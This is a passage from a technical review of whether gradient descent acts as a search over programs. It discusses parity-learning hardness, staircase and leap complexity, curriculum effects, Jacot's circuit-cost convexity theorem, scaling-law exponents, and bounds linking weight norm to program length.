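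When four of 51 bits are relevant and a neuron's weights are all equal, the gradient on a relevant weight is about 16 times as large as on an irrelevant one. Both are small, about 0.001 and 0.00007 times the neuron's outgoing weight. Over many steps, the relevant weights grow. The error doesn't show this progress, because the network predicts no better than chance until it uses all the relevant bits. For a simplified architecture, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training.

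Finding the subset with statistical queries takes on the order of n^k attempts, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify it. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that fully connected networks need at least on the order of n^(k−1) gradient steps on fresh examples, and a proof of this bound for noisy gradient descent on the full distribution.

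For 100 input bits, increasing the number of relevant bits from three to ten raises the circuit size from 8 gates to 36. The conjectured minimum number of training steps rises from about 10,000 to 10^18, ignoring constants. At a million steps per second, 10^18 steps would take about 30,000 years. Circuit size is therefore a very poor guide to training time, at least when the network is trained only on the labels, without intermediate targets.

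### Circuits that no efficient method can learn

Gaussian elimination does much better than gradient descent, but it needs every label to be right. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. A set of 50 examples has no wrong labels with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so for 50 bits one can repeat the elimination on a few hundred sets and check each answer on further examples. For 1,000 bits, one would need about 10^46 sets. Better methods exist, but no published one runs in polynomial time.

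Statistical queries are much less affected by wrong labels, which only weaken the correlations. Barak and colleagues report the common belief that learning noisy parities of k bits takes on the order of n^(ck) steps with any method, for some constant c. If so, no method can do much better than SGD at learning parities of a few bits when some labels are wrong.

Several cryptographic schemes depend on the assumption that noisy parity is hard. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) assumes that, at some fixed rate of wrong labels, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem, and uses this to prove a hardness result for every efficient learner. The learner may output any efficient program as its predictor, so using a different type of network doesn't help.

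Some circuits are hard to learn even when every label is correct. Examples include circuits that compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. No learner can predict new outputs of a truly random function better than chance, because they are independent of the outputs it has seen. An efficient learner that beat chance on a pseudorandom function would therefore provide an efficient test to tell the two apart. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that there are.

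For example, a circuit of some tens of thousands of gates can compute one output bit of the AES cipher with a fixed 128-bit key. A wrong key matches each label with probability about one half, so 150 examples are almost certainly enough to rule out all the wrong keys. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation can find the right key.

This barrier is stronger than the NP-hardness of finding the smallest circuit that fits some data, because it holds for a random key and prevents efficient training from finding even a huge circuit that predicts slightly better than chance. So if one-way functions exist, the strong version of the program-search claim is false for any efficient training method when applied to all small circuits.

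### The memory of the program and the memory of the learner

A program that computes a parity in one pass needs a single bit of working memory. Finding that program by Gaussian elimination can take 2,550 bits for 50-bit inputs, because the algorithm has to store up to 50 equations of 51 bits each.

A learner can use far less memory if it has plenty of examples. It can hold one candidate subset at a time, check it against fresh examples, and move to the next candidate at the first mismatch. This takes little more than 50 bits. But ruling out a wrong candidate takes two examples on average, so the learner may need about 2 × 10^15 examples.

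In 2016 Ran Raz proved that there is no good compromise between these methods. Any learner of n-bit parities needs either memory on the order of n² bits or a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. Learning a parity can therefore take thousands or millions of bits of memory, even though computing it takes only one.

Moshkovitz and Tishby (2017), in *Mixing Complexity and its Applications to Neural Networks*, applied this kind of result to SGD. SGD keeps nothing from an example except the update it makes to the weights, so the weights are its whole memory. Moshkovitz and Tishby call a class of functions "mixing" if the table of all functions against all inputs looks like a table of random bits. A learner with too little memory needs a huge number of examples to learn such a class, because most of the candidate functions remain about equally plausible after any update. Parities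 are mixing, but threshold functions, which give 1 up to some unknown cut-off and 0 beyond it, are not. A learner can learn a threshold function by storing only the tightest known lower and upper bounds on the cut-off.

Moshkovitz and Tishby's theorem about mixing classes applies only to learners with at most about 1.25 × log₂(number of functions) bits of memory. For 50-bit parities that is 63 bits, less than two 32-bit weights take up, so the theorem doesn't support their conclusion that neural networks can't learn mixing classes. Raz's bound is much stronger, but it doesn't explain the failures in experiments either. In the 2017 experiment with 30 input bits, the network had about 9,600 weights, or some 300,000 bits at 32 bits each, while n², the scale of Raz's memory bound, is only 900. The network had ample memory but lacked a gradient that depended on the subset. The memory bounds also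 assume that examples arrive once in a stream, whereas many training runs go through a stored data set repeatedly.

### When gradient descent can run any program

Three results seem to contradict these barriers. In the best known, Abbe and Sandon show that SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn, including parities. For each algorithm, they construct a network with starting weights that contain the learning algorithm but no information about the particular function to be learned.

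The network consists of a circuit and a memory. The circuit carries out the algorithm's computations. Its neurons use an activation function with flat stretches, and their inputs always fall on those stretches, so the gradient for their weights is zero and SGD does not change them. In the memory, certain weights each store a bit. Control neurons determine whether the gradient reaches a given memory weight. When it does, the step size is such that one update sets the bit to the desired value.

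Each new example then triggers one round of the algorithm. For parity, the network performs Gaussian elimination on the examples while SGD updates its weights. If the network predicts a label correctly, the error is zero and no weight changes, so the algorithm would miss that example. Abbe and Sandon's general construction prevents this with extra random input bits. The result still holds with a small amount of noise in the weights, but fails if SGD averages over large enough batches.

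In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2019), Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang put the program in the training data instead. Online gradient descent updates the weights after each example. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit not yet set. The researchers designed short sequences of examples that act as instructions. One sequence copies a bit from one weight to another, one resets a weight to 0, and another writes the NAND of two bits into a third weight. Repeating the whole data set in the same order runs a chosen circuit repeatedly, with each round's output as the next round's input.

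In this way, gradient descent can carry out any computation that needs a polynomial amount of memory, even when it is training only a support vector machine (a simple linear classifier) or a network with one hidden layer. Predicting the details of a training run can therefore be extremely hard. For example, deciding whether the first weight ever becomes positive is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. But whoever prepares the training examples must already know the program, so this result doesn't show whether gradient descent can find one.

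The third result comes closer to a search. In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Kakade and colleagues describe a single architecture that does as well as any efficient learning algorithm with a short program, without having that algorithm built in. The network applies the same small set of weights at every position and in every layer. With suitable weights, each layer carries out one step of a Turing machine. The number of weights depends on the number of states in the machine, but not on the amount of data or the running time.

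Goel and colleagues find these weights by drawing them at random. For a machine with s states, a draw succeeds with probability at least s^(−cs²) for some constant c. They repeat the draws and keep the network that predicts best on a separate set of examples. SGD doesn't adjust the shared weights, because their step size is zero. It only copies the training examples into the first layer, where the Turing machine can read them.

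For any fixed s, the number of draws is constant, so the total time is polynomial, but the constant can be enormous. For a machine with ten states, the guaranteed probability is one in 10^100 even with c = 1. Goel and colleagues say their constants are far too large for practical use. Their procedure resembles Levin search because it tries short programs until one works, and the gradient doesn't guide the choice.

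In all three constructions, the program comes from the designer of the starting weights, the designer of the data set, or a long series of random draws, rather than from the gradient. The gradient is used to write bits into memory. The claim that gradient descent is program search requires the gradient to lead from ordinary random weights to a good program, on data that nobody arranged for the purpose. The constructions do show that any proof that SGD fails must specify the network, its starting weights, the batch size and the precision, because SGD without such restrictions can learn whatever any efficient method can.

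Abbe and Sandon consider standard architectures, such as fully connected networks, with independent Gaussian starting weights. They conjecture that neither SGD nor full-batch gradient descent will learn a target in a polynomial number of steps if the target's average squared correlation with every neuron is negligible before training. The parity of a large subset of the input bits is such a target, even though a small circuit can compute it.

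## Which circuits can gradient descent find, and by what route?

A network that can't learn the parity of ten hidden bits can learn it quickly when that parity is one term in a longer sum. The extra terms complicate the target, but they let the error fall as soon as the network gets part of the answer right. Gradient descent can learn a circuit when each part lowers the error before the network has learned the rest.

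### A staircase of parities

Write each input bit as +1 or −1, so that the product of several bits is their parity. Now compare two targets that depend on the same three hidden bits among n:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The sum equals x₁(1 + x₂(1 + x₃)), so it takes two multiplications and two additions, while the product takes only the two multiplications.

Consider a hidden neuron with small weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the three relevant bits. As long as the network's output is still close to 0, the average gradient changes the weights at roughly these rates, leaving out constants and smaller terms:

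| Weight | Rate for x₁x₂x₃ | Rate for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂w₃ | 1 |
| w₂ | w₁w₃ | w₁ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ |

When the target is the sum, w₁ grows immediately because x₁ alone correlates with the target. A larger w₁ makes w₂ grow, and the two together make w₃ grow. Even if all three start at 0, they follow t, t²/2 and t⁴/8, where t is the training time.

When the target is the product, each weight grows at a rate equal to the other two multiplied together. Weights typically start at about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 bits, so each grows at a rate of only 0.01 at first and takes about 9 units of time to reach 1. The steps must also be small, around n^(−3/2) or 0.001, because gradients from single examples are very noisy. Learning the product therefore takes about 9,000 steps, on the order of n², whereas learning the sum takes on the order of n.

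Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved a precise version of this in *The merged-staircase property* for networks with one hidden layer and mean-field scaling. Such a network can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to n only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The sum above meets this condition. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ doesn't, and the network can't learn it this way because w₂ and w₃ can each grow only if the other is not close to zero, and both start at practically zero when n is very large.

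The condition is also nearly sufficient. One exception is the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which stays the same if we swap x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. The weights on x₁ and x₂ therefore grow equally, and the network never learns to pair x₃ with x₁ rather than x₂. Choosing the terms' coefficients at random removes such symmetries with probability 1.

### Leap complexity

Every function on bits is a weighted sum of parities. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) uses this fact to define a function's leap. For each order of the terms, there is a largest number of new variables that any one term adds, and the leap is the smallest such number over all orders. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, because the last term adds four new variables even after the other two.

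They conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network, trained on a fresh example at each step, needs about n^(L−1) steps for a target with leap L, and about n steps if L is 1. For ten relevant bits among 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ | 10 | 10^18 |
| x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₁₀ | 5 | 10^8 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁⋯x₁₀ | 1 | 100 |

The full staircase has the largest circuit of the three but trains by far the fastest. The extra terms don't help kernel methods, which need on the order of 10^20 examples in every row.

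In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden neurons on 100-bit inputs. The target had four terms, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each containing all the variables of the one before. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another term. The longest flat period came before the last term, which adds five variables, compared with four for each of the two terms before it.

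The proof covers less than the conjecture. It assumes normally distributed inputs instead of bits, certain polynomials as targets, and a single hidden layer. It also assumes the layers are trained one after the other, with limits on the weights.

The leap can also understate the difficulty of learning a function that depends on many bits. For example, x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … plus a parity of many of the same bits has leap 1, because the single-variable terms reveal all the relevant bits. But the network still has to compute the parity, which may be hard for SGD to learn even after training has identified those bits.

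### Trees of gates

Many circuits don't compute a convenient sum of easier terms. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, studied circuits arranged as binary trees. Gates combine neighbouring input bits in pairs, further gates combine the results in pairs, and so on until one bit remains. Each gate can compute any function of its two inputs, so these circuits can compute every parity. They trained a network with the same wiring, using a small ReLU network in place of each gate, one layer at a time from the inputs.

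A circuit satisfies a condition called local correlation if every gate that affects the output correlates with the final label more than a constant guess would, by some margin. If this condition holds, the input bits are independent, and none of them is nearly constant, the network learns to compute the label without error. The number of examples and steps is polynomial in the number of inputs and in one over the margin.

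The reason is easiest to see for a single gate, which has only four input patterns. If the gate is an OR that correlates positively with the label, the label is more often 1 for the patterns 01, 10 and 11 than for 00. Gradient descent raises the small network's output on those three patterns and lowers it on 00, which produces an OR. If the gate has no correlation with the label, training pushes the output towards the same value on all four patterns, so the next layer receives a constant and the information is lost.

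Parity of fair random bits fails the condition, but parity of biased bits can satisfy it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained an ordinary network with 128 hidden neurons to compute the parity of five of its 128 input bits. The network learned the parity perfectly when each bit was +1 with probability 0.6, but failed completely when the bits were fair.

Each bit then has an average of 0.2. Multiplying a relevant bit by the label leaves the product of the other four relevant bits, which averages 0.2^4 = 0.0016. Multiplying an irrelevant bit by the label gives a product of six bits, which averages 0.2^6 = 0.000064, or 25 times less. The average for a relevant bit shrinks quickly as the number of relevant bits grows, and with ten it is only about 0.0000005.

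Both runs had the same target function, and therefore the same smallest circuit. Only the inputs changed, so circuit size alone can't determine what gradient descent finds.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also proved that their method exactly recovers any tree of AND and OR gates, with or without negated outputs, when the data comes from some distribution suited to that tree. To generate an example, one picks the label first and works down the tree, choosing for each gate a random input pattern that gives the required output. Every gate's correlation with the label is then at least (2/3)^depth, which is 1.7% for a tree with 1,024 inputs.

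It is less clear whether natural data has this property. As a rough check, they trained a network on a single 3 × 3-pixel patch from each photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The right label was among its five best guesses 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. So even a tiny piece of a photograph carries some information about its label, but the check doesn't cover gates in the middle of a circuit. Their theorem also assumes that the network has the correct wiring in advance, which ordinary training has to discover.

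### Supplying the intermediate answers

Another way to make parity learnable is to train the network on partial parities as well as the final one. In the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, Vaintrob described a four-bit version in which the network has to output x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₁x₂x₃x₄. For 16 bits there are 15 outputs, arranged as a binary tree. Kernel methods still need exponential time or data for this task, but ordinary training works in practice.

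Vaintrob and a collaborator looked at where the partial results appear in the network. With 8 bits, the first layer already showed some learning of the full parity. With 16 bits, the network first learned the 4-bit and 8-bit parities in its early layers and then combined them. This was informal work in progress, so the results are suggestive at most.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to compute parity by writing out the partial parities one at a time. A single gradient update is enough with teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own attempts. Without teacher forcing, the number of updates grows only logarithmically, provided that extra data lets the model check its intermediate steps.

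The written steps make the search much smaller. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight relevant bits from 100. With seven written steps, training has to find the right pair among at most 5,565 at each step. However, whoever writes the training examples has to know the subset and the order of the steps. Kim and Suzuki also build in the operation that multiplies two bits, so training only has to find which bits to multiply.

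In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) need less help of this kind. Their task resembles following one cup through a series of shuffles. The input lists k shuffles of N objects and a starting position. A hidden shuffle comes before each listed one. The hidden shuffles are the same in every example, and the model has to learn them. With 16 hidden shuffles of five objects, the model has only 111 bits to learn, and a transformer with five layers can compute the answer.

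If the training data contains only the full task, any learner limited to statistical queries needs a number of queries, or a precision, that grows exponentially with k. As with parity, partial solutions don't correlate with the right answer. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent succeeds with polynomially many examples if the data also contains shorter versions of the task, with one hidden shuffle, two, four and so on. It succeeds because each layer learns to join two results from the layer below.

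Training can mix all lengths together instead of starting with the short versions. The gradient for a layer then stays close to zero until the layer below it works, so the layers still learn in order. The proof uses a simplified transformer with some weights fixed in advance, but an experiment with a standard transformer gave a similar result. It learned to follow four hidden shuffles from 100,000 examples that mixed lengths of one, two and four, but failed when trained only on examples of length four.

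Unlike hidden-subset parity, text and computer code contain easy and hard uses of the same operations. These experiments suggest that training on the easy uses could give a network the parts it needs for the hard ones, but they don't measure how much ordinary text works this way.

### Learning in stages

If gradient descent builds complicated functions out of simpler ones, the network's function should become more complex during training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Kalimeris and colleagues found this pattern. Early in training, a linear classifier accounted for most of what the network had learned, and the network learned more complicated functions later.

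A common explanation uses saddles, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. For example, suppose a network outputs a × b × x when the correct output is s × x, and both weights start at 0.001. Each weight grows at a rate of about s times the other, so both grow exponentially. They approach their final size after roughly 7 units of time if s is 1, and after roughly 58 if s is 0.1.

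A network with one such pair for each of the two features would therefore learn the strong feature, stay near a saddle for a long time, and then learn the weak one. In 2026 Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham proposed that this movement from saddle to saddle explains simplicity bias in many architectures. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) places it among several recent accounts that attribute simplicity to the course of training as well as to the architecture.

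The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare a network to a compressor that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and the uncertainty it leaves about the labels. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and leaves half a bit of uncertainty per label, while a better rule takes 500 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. The better rule gives a shorter total description once there are more than 1,125 labels. In experiments on partly artificial data, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor as the amount of data grew.

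An early preference for simple features can also hurt learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites another team's finding that this preference is so extreme in transformers that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets.

Growing complexity alone is weak evidence for program search. Kernel methods also fit some functions sooner than others, even though they never build new intermediate values. The staircase results are stronger evidence because learning the early terms makes the later ones much faster to learn, which doesn't happen with kernel methods.

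### Do related programs lie close together?

Furman suggests that simple programs may lie on the way to more complicated ones. This is part of a broader hypothesis, which he calls speculative and imprecise, that programs with shared parts are close together in weight space and linked by fairly direct paths. If so, gradient descent could extend a program it has already found instead of searching through all programs.

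For SGD to reach a circuit by first learning a simpler one, the simpler circuit must lower the error as well as share parts with the full circuit. A circuit for the parity of nine of the ten relevant bits contains eight of the full circuit's nine exclusive-ors, but it predicts the full parity no better than chance, so nothing pushes SGD towards it from random weights.

The hypothesis could still be right about what happens once a network has learned the nine-bit parity. An experiment could test this by using staircases to teach one network the parity of nine of the relevant bits and another the parity of nine irrelevant bits, then training both on the ten-bit parity. Neither network's output would initially correlate with the new labels, so a consistent difference in training time would have to come from the networks' internal parts.

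Given the growth rates above, the first network should find the tenth bit quickly, because its other nine weights are already large. But training might first erase the nine-bit parity, whose output now only adds to the error. If shared parts gave no advantage here or in similar pairs of tasks, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The experimenter would have to decide in advance what counts as sharing parts, because if "nearby" just means "quick to learn next", no result could refute the hypothesis.

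### Modular or minimal?

In the discussion published by Lucius and colleagues, Vaintrob argued that because SGD improves its current solution in small steps, it usually can't reach the most economical one. He expected it to often arrive at a more modular solution, with more separate parts than the smallest circuit has.

His main example is networks that learn to combine elements of a group, such as shuffles carried out one after another. In Hänni's summary of the emerging picture, the network adds together the outputs of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance. Each circuit can lower the error a little without the others, so SGD can reach the solution gradually, but together the circuits are larger than a single accurate circuit would need to be. Vaintrob added that training can later edit a modular solution into a more efficient one, so the final network may not clearly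 show how training produced it.

The 16-bit ladder doesn't distinguish this prediction from a preference for small circuits, because the modular solution is also the smaller one. With two neurons per exclusive-or, a tree computes all 15 parities with 30 neurons, as long as the network can carry finished results forward. A single hidden layer built from the zigzag formula uses 64. A better test would use a task where the smallest known circuit has no useful intermediate results but a larger circuit has some. On Vaintrob's view, SGD would find the larger one.

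## Does keeping the weights small keep the circuit small?

Most training runs penalise large weights, usually through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours a small sum of squared weights. If small weights went together with small circuits, this penalty would supply the preference for simplicity that the basic loss lacks. Jacot (2026) proved a result of this kind in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, but for a different penalty.

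### Circuit size at a given accuracy

Jacot studies functions on real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate. The circuit receives its inputs as binary numbers and returns a binary number. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit whose typical error is at most ε, where the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. For many functions, the size grows as a power of 1/ε:

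C(f, ε) ≤ (c/ε)^γ

The exponent γ describes how fast the number of gates grows as the error ε shrinks. For example, twice-differentiable functions of ten numbers typically have γ = 10/2 = 5, so halving the error takes 2^5 = 32 times as many gates. A function with an exact circuit, such as parity, satisfies the inequality for every γ, because its circuit stops growing as ε shrinks. The smallest c for which the inequality holds at every ε can serve as a measure of f's complexity, and doubling f doubles this measure.

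### Why averages stay cheap

Jacot's first theorem states that if γ is greater than 2, then

cost of (f₁ + … + f_m) ≤ A × (cost of f₁ + … + cost of f_m)

where A depends on γ but not on the number of functions. The set of functions below a given cost is then convex up to a constant, because an average of any number of its members costs at most A times the limit.

This is surprising, since the obvious circuit for an average contains a separate circuit for every function in it. Suppose we average a million functions, each with c = 1 and γ = 4, and allow an error of about 1%. Each function needs up to 100^4 = 10^8 gates, so the obvious circuit needs up to 10^14. The Monte Carlo method averages only a random sample of the functions. The sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so 10,000 functions are enough, and they need up to 10^12 gates.

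Multilevel Monte Carlo saves more gates by writing each function as a rough version plus a series of corrections, each about half as large as the one before. With γ = 4, each correction takes 16 times as many gates as the previous one. But smaller corrections add less sampling error, so the circuit can include fewer samples of them, ideally about 8 times fewer at each level. Each level then takes 16/8 = 2 times as many gates as the one before, so the finest level dominates the total. That level needs only a few samples, so the whole average takes a constant times 10^8 gates, however many functions it contains. Jacot's deliberately generous count puts the constant in the low thousands. The final circuit isn't random, because if random choices give a small error on average, some particular choice does at least as well.

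In general, the cost changes by a factor of 2^((γ−2)/2) from one level to the next. If γ is below 2, this factor is less than 1 and the roughest levels dominate the total. The total is then about 1/ε² gates, which is more than the (1/ε)^γ that a single function needs, so the argument fails. Jacot therefore calls the range above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo".

Convexity is attractive because a bowl-shaped error has no false minima on a convex set, whereas the minimum circuit size problem normally has no such structure. But it doesn't guarantee a fast search, because the set can have an enormous number of corners. Jacot describes functions that are nearly corners, each of which evaluates a single binary circuit on a grid of points and interpolates between them. The standard Frank–Wolfe method would repeatedly add the corner that best matches the remaining error. He suggests that its running time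 might be exponential only in the size of the largest circuit in the sum, which would help if the target is a sum of many small circuits. With a hidden parity there is only one circuit to add, so finding the first corner is the whole problem.

### Cutting a network down at random

To connect circuits with training, Jacot turns to residual networks, in which every layer adds its result to its input. He starts from a weighted sum of the absolute weights:

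R_lin(w) = Σ |w_i| × (typical change in the output per unit change in w_i)

A large weight adds little to this sum if the output hardly depends on it. If the sum is small, one can delete most of the network at random. For each weight, draw a whole number P_i from a Poisson distribution with mean λ_i, and multiply the weight by P_i/λ_i. The multiplier is 1 on average, and every weight with P_i = 0 disappears. If a_i is the ith term of R_lin, then

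expected squared error ≈ Σ a_i²/λ_i

expected number of remaining weights ≤ Σ λ_i

The best choice makes each λ_i proportional to a_i. If we then allow an error of ε, at most R_lin²/ε² weights remain on average. For example, a network with R_lin = 5 and an allowed error of 0.1 needs 2,500 connections, whether it started with a million weights or a billion. The arithmetic for each connection takes a modest number of gates, so the circuit's size is also about R_lin²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

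This calculation assumes that the output responds linearly to changes in the weights, which is only approximately true. For the rigorous proof, Jacot uses a stricter measure, R(w), which also accounts for how large each neuron's value can get and how much later layers can amplify an error. R(w) is harder to compute and not exactly convex.

### From circuits to networks and back

The main theorem also covers the opposite direction. To turn a circuit into a network, Jacot replaces AND and OR with the minimum and maximum of two numbers, which a few relu neurons can compute. He then adds up networks for a series of increasingly accurate circuits. Apart from constants and logarithms, the two directions give the following for any ω above 1:

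- If circuits of size (1/ε)^ω approximate f, then residual networks with R of about (1/ε)^(ω−1) do too.
- Pruning those networks gives circuits of size R²/ε² = (1/ε)^(2ω).

The round trip can therefore square the number of gates. The network with the smallest R might give a circuit of a million gates when a thousand would be enough.

The theorem also requires that similar inputs give similar outputs. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold has a tiny circuit but fails this condition. The step from circuits to networks measures the error on the worst input instead of the average one, and counts gates in a way that favours circuits with few layers. Jacot thinks these two details are probably artefacts of the proof.

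A deeper cause of the squaring may be that the best circuits for different accuracies might have nothing in common internally, while R requires a network's intermediate values to respond smoothly to its inputs. The guarantee is much better if the function is a chain of smooth steps. For twice-differentiable steps that depend on ten numbers, the ideal γ is 5 and the guaranteed γ is 6.5 instead of 10.

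### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that gradient descent finds weights with a small R, and Jacot names this as the main task ahead. His preliminary work suggests that in very large networks the barriers between solutions disappear, which would leave only saddles. Each escape from a saddle would roughly correspond to learning another small circuit, as in the staircase experiments.

The absence of barriers would not be enough, though. The tensor networks studied by Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues always had a path to lower loss, but for parity that path was almost flat. Parity also has a small R, because it has a small circuit. Adding R to the loss wouldn't help find the hidden subset, because R depends on the weights and inputs but not on the labels. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can find a small circuit for every function that has one, even if the circuit it finds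 may be as large as the square of that size. A convergence theorem would therefore have to restrict the target functions or allow networks of exponential size. The second is possible in principle, because the convergence Jacot hopes to prove is for infinitely wide networks.

Nobody has proved that ordinary weight decay minimises R or R_lin either. The penalties can differ, for example, on a chain of L weights that multiply a single input of size 1. If the product of the weights is p, each term of R_lin equals p, so R_lin = L × p. The smallest sum of squared weights with that product is L × p^(2/L). For two weights, both penalties are 2p. For ten weights and p = 0.01, R_lin is 0.1, while the sum of squares is about 4. Doubling p would then double R_lin but raise the sum of squares by only 15%.

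In a deep chain, most of the weight decay penalty therefore comes from having the chain at all, and much less from its effect on the output. Earlier work that Jacot cites found that weight decay in deep fully connected networks favours functions of low rank, meaning roughly that few independent quantities pass through the layers. Weight decay can help a network that has memorised modular addition find a general rule, but Jacot's theorem doesn't explain why.

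### Are language models in the right range?

Jacot also extends the counting bound to approximate circuits. A circuit with error ε has about (1/ε)^γ gates, so with N examples the squared error on new inputs can exceed that on the examples by about (1/ε)^γ/N. Balancing this against the circuit's own squared error, ε², gives

mean squared error ≈ N^(−2/(2+γ))

apart from logarithms. In practice, the loss of language models also falls as a power of the amount of training text, N^(−α). If the two exponents are the same, then γ = 2/α − 2, and the convex range γ > 2 corresponds to α < 0.5. Jacot takes α = 0.095 from measurements by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and concludes that γ is about 18. His own formula gives 19.

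The figure of 0.095 is probably too low for this purpose. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, quote the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, in which the loss falls to zero with unlimited data and model size. But no model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero, and the theorem concerns only the excess above that floor. Suppose that ten times as much data lowers the loss from 3 to 2.5. Without a floor, α is 0.08 and γ is 23. With a floor of 1.8, the excess falls from 1.2 to 0.7, so α is 0.23 and γ is 6.5.

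DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study fitted a floor and found a data exponent of 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the study's data and got 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Other kinds of data can give much higher exponents. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports 0.57 for a model trained on data from about 200 million cells. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small transformers learned to predict random walks on a network of 8,000 points, and the exponent averaged 1.03.

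| Training data | α | γ = 2/α − 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Kaplan and colleagues (no floor) | 0.095 | 19.1 |
| Text, Chinchilla | 0.285 | 5.0 |
| Text, refitted in *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.366 | 3.5 |
| Single cells | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| Random walks | 1.03 | about 0 |

By this calculation, text is in the convex range but much closer to its edge than Jacot's figure suggests, and the last two data sets are outside it. The fitted curves are also less certain than the decimals imply. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for alternatives that fitted each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When these alternatives were extended to much larger models, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

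The conversion also treats a language model's loss, the cross-entropy, as a squared error. The amount by which it exceeds its floor measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For small errors, this excess is roughly proportional to the square of the error if the true probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. But if the next word is certain and the model gives it a probability of 99%, the cross-entropy is about 0.01, while the squared error is 0.0001. If the loss were always proportional to the unsquared error, the formula would be γ = 1/α − 2, and the two Chinchilla exponents would give 1.5 and 0.7, both outside the convex range. Text contains both predictable and unpredictable words, so neither formula is clearly right.

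An even bigger problem is that slow learning doesn't imply a large γ. The theorem gives a rate for a learner that finds small circuits, and a worse learner can be slow on an easy function. Kernel methods need trillions of examples to learn a ten-bit parity, even though a 36-gate circuit computes it. The exponent is evidence about γ only if language models already learn about as fast as a circuit minimiser would, which is part of what the theory is meant to establish.

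Another explanation of the exponent doesn't involve circuits. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derived it from two properties of the text: how quickly correlations between words fade with distance, and how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched the learning curves of small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia.

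### Weight norm and program length

Another theorem applies to the usual weight-decay penalty and to programs instead of circuits. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a transformer that applies the same block over and over and adds one position to its context each time, so that its memory can grow without limit. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ, up to some maximum. For the networks that compute a function f,

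smallest sum of squared weights / δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The same holds for the sum of absolute weights, divided by δ.

The proof needs fixed precision because it ensures that every non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the sum, so a small sum means few non-zero weights. We can describe the network by listing those weights. If there are k of them, recording the position of each takes about log₂ k bits. A small norm therefore implies a short program.

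For the other direction, Musat stores the program in the weights. The positions of the non-zero weights in a large, mostly zero matrix can hold about log₂ k bits per non-zero weight. A small additional circuit reads these positions, and the rest of the network runs the result as a program on a universal machine. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. But the theorem describes only the limit of very long programs. At a million bits, the matrix size chosen in the proof leads to about 375,000 non-zero weights.

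The theorem concerns the best possible network, and Musat stresses that it doesn't cover training. A small weight norm also doesn't imply a small circuit in this architecture, because K(f) ignores running time. For example, a network running the earlier page-long program, which finds a function needing more than 30,000 gates, would have a small weight norm but would have to loop for an extremely long time.

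Musat also found that the result doesn't easily extend from the smallest network to a prior over all networks. Suppose one draws the weights independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output.

### Training on the description length itself

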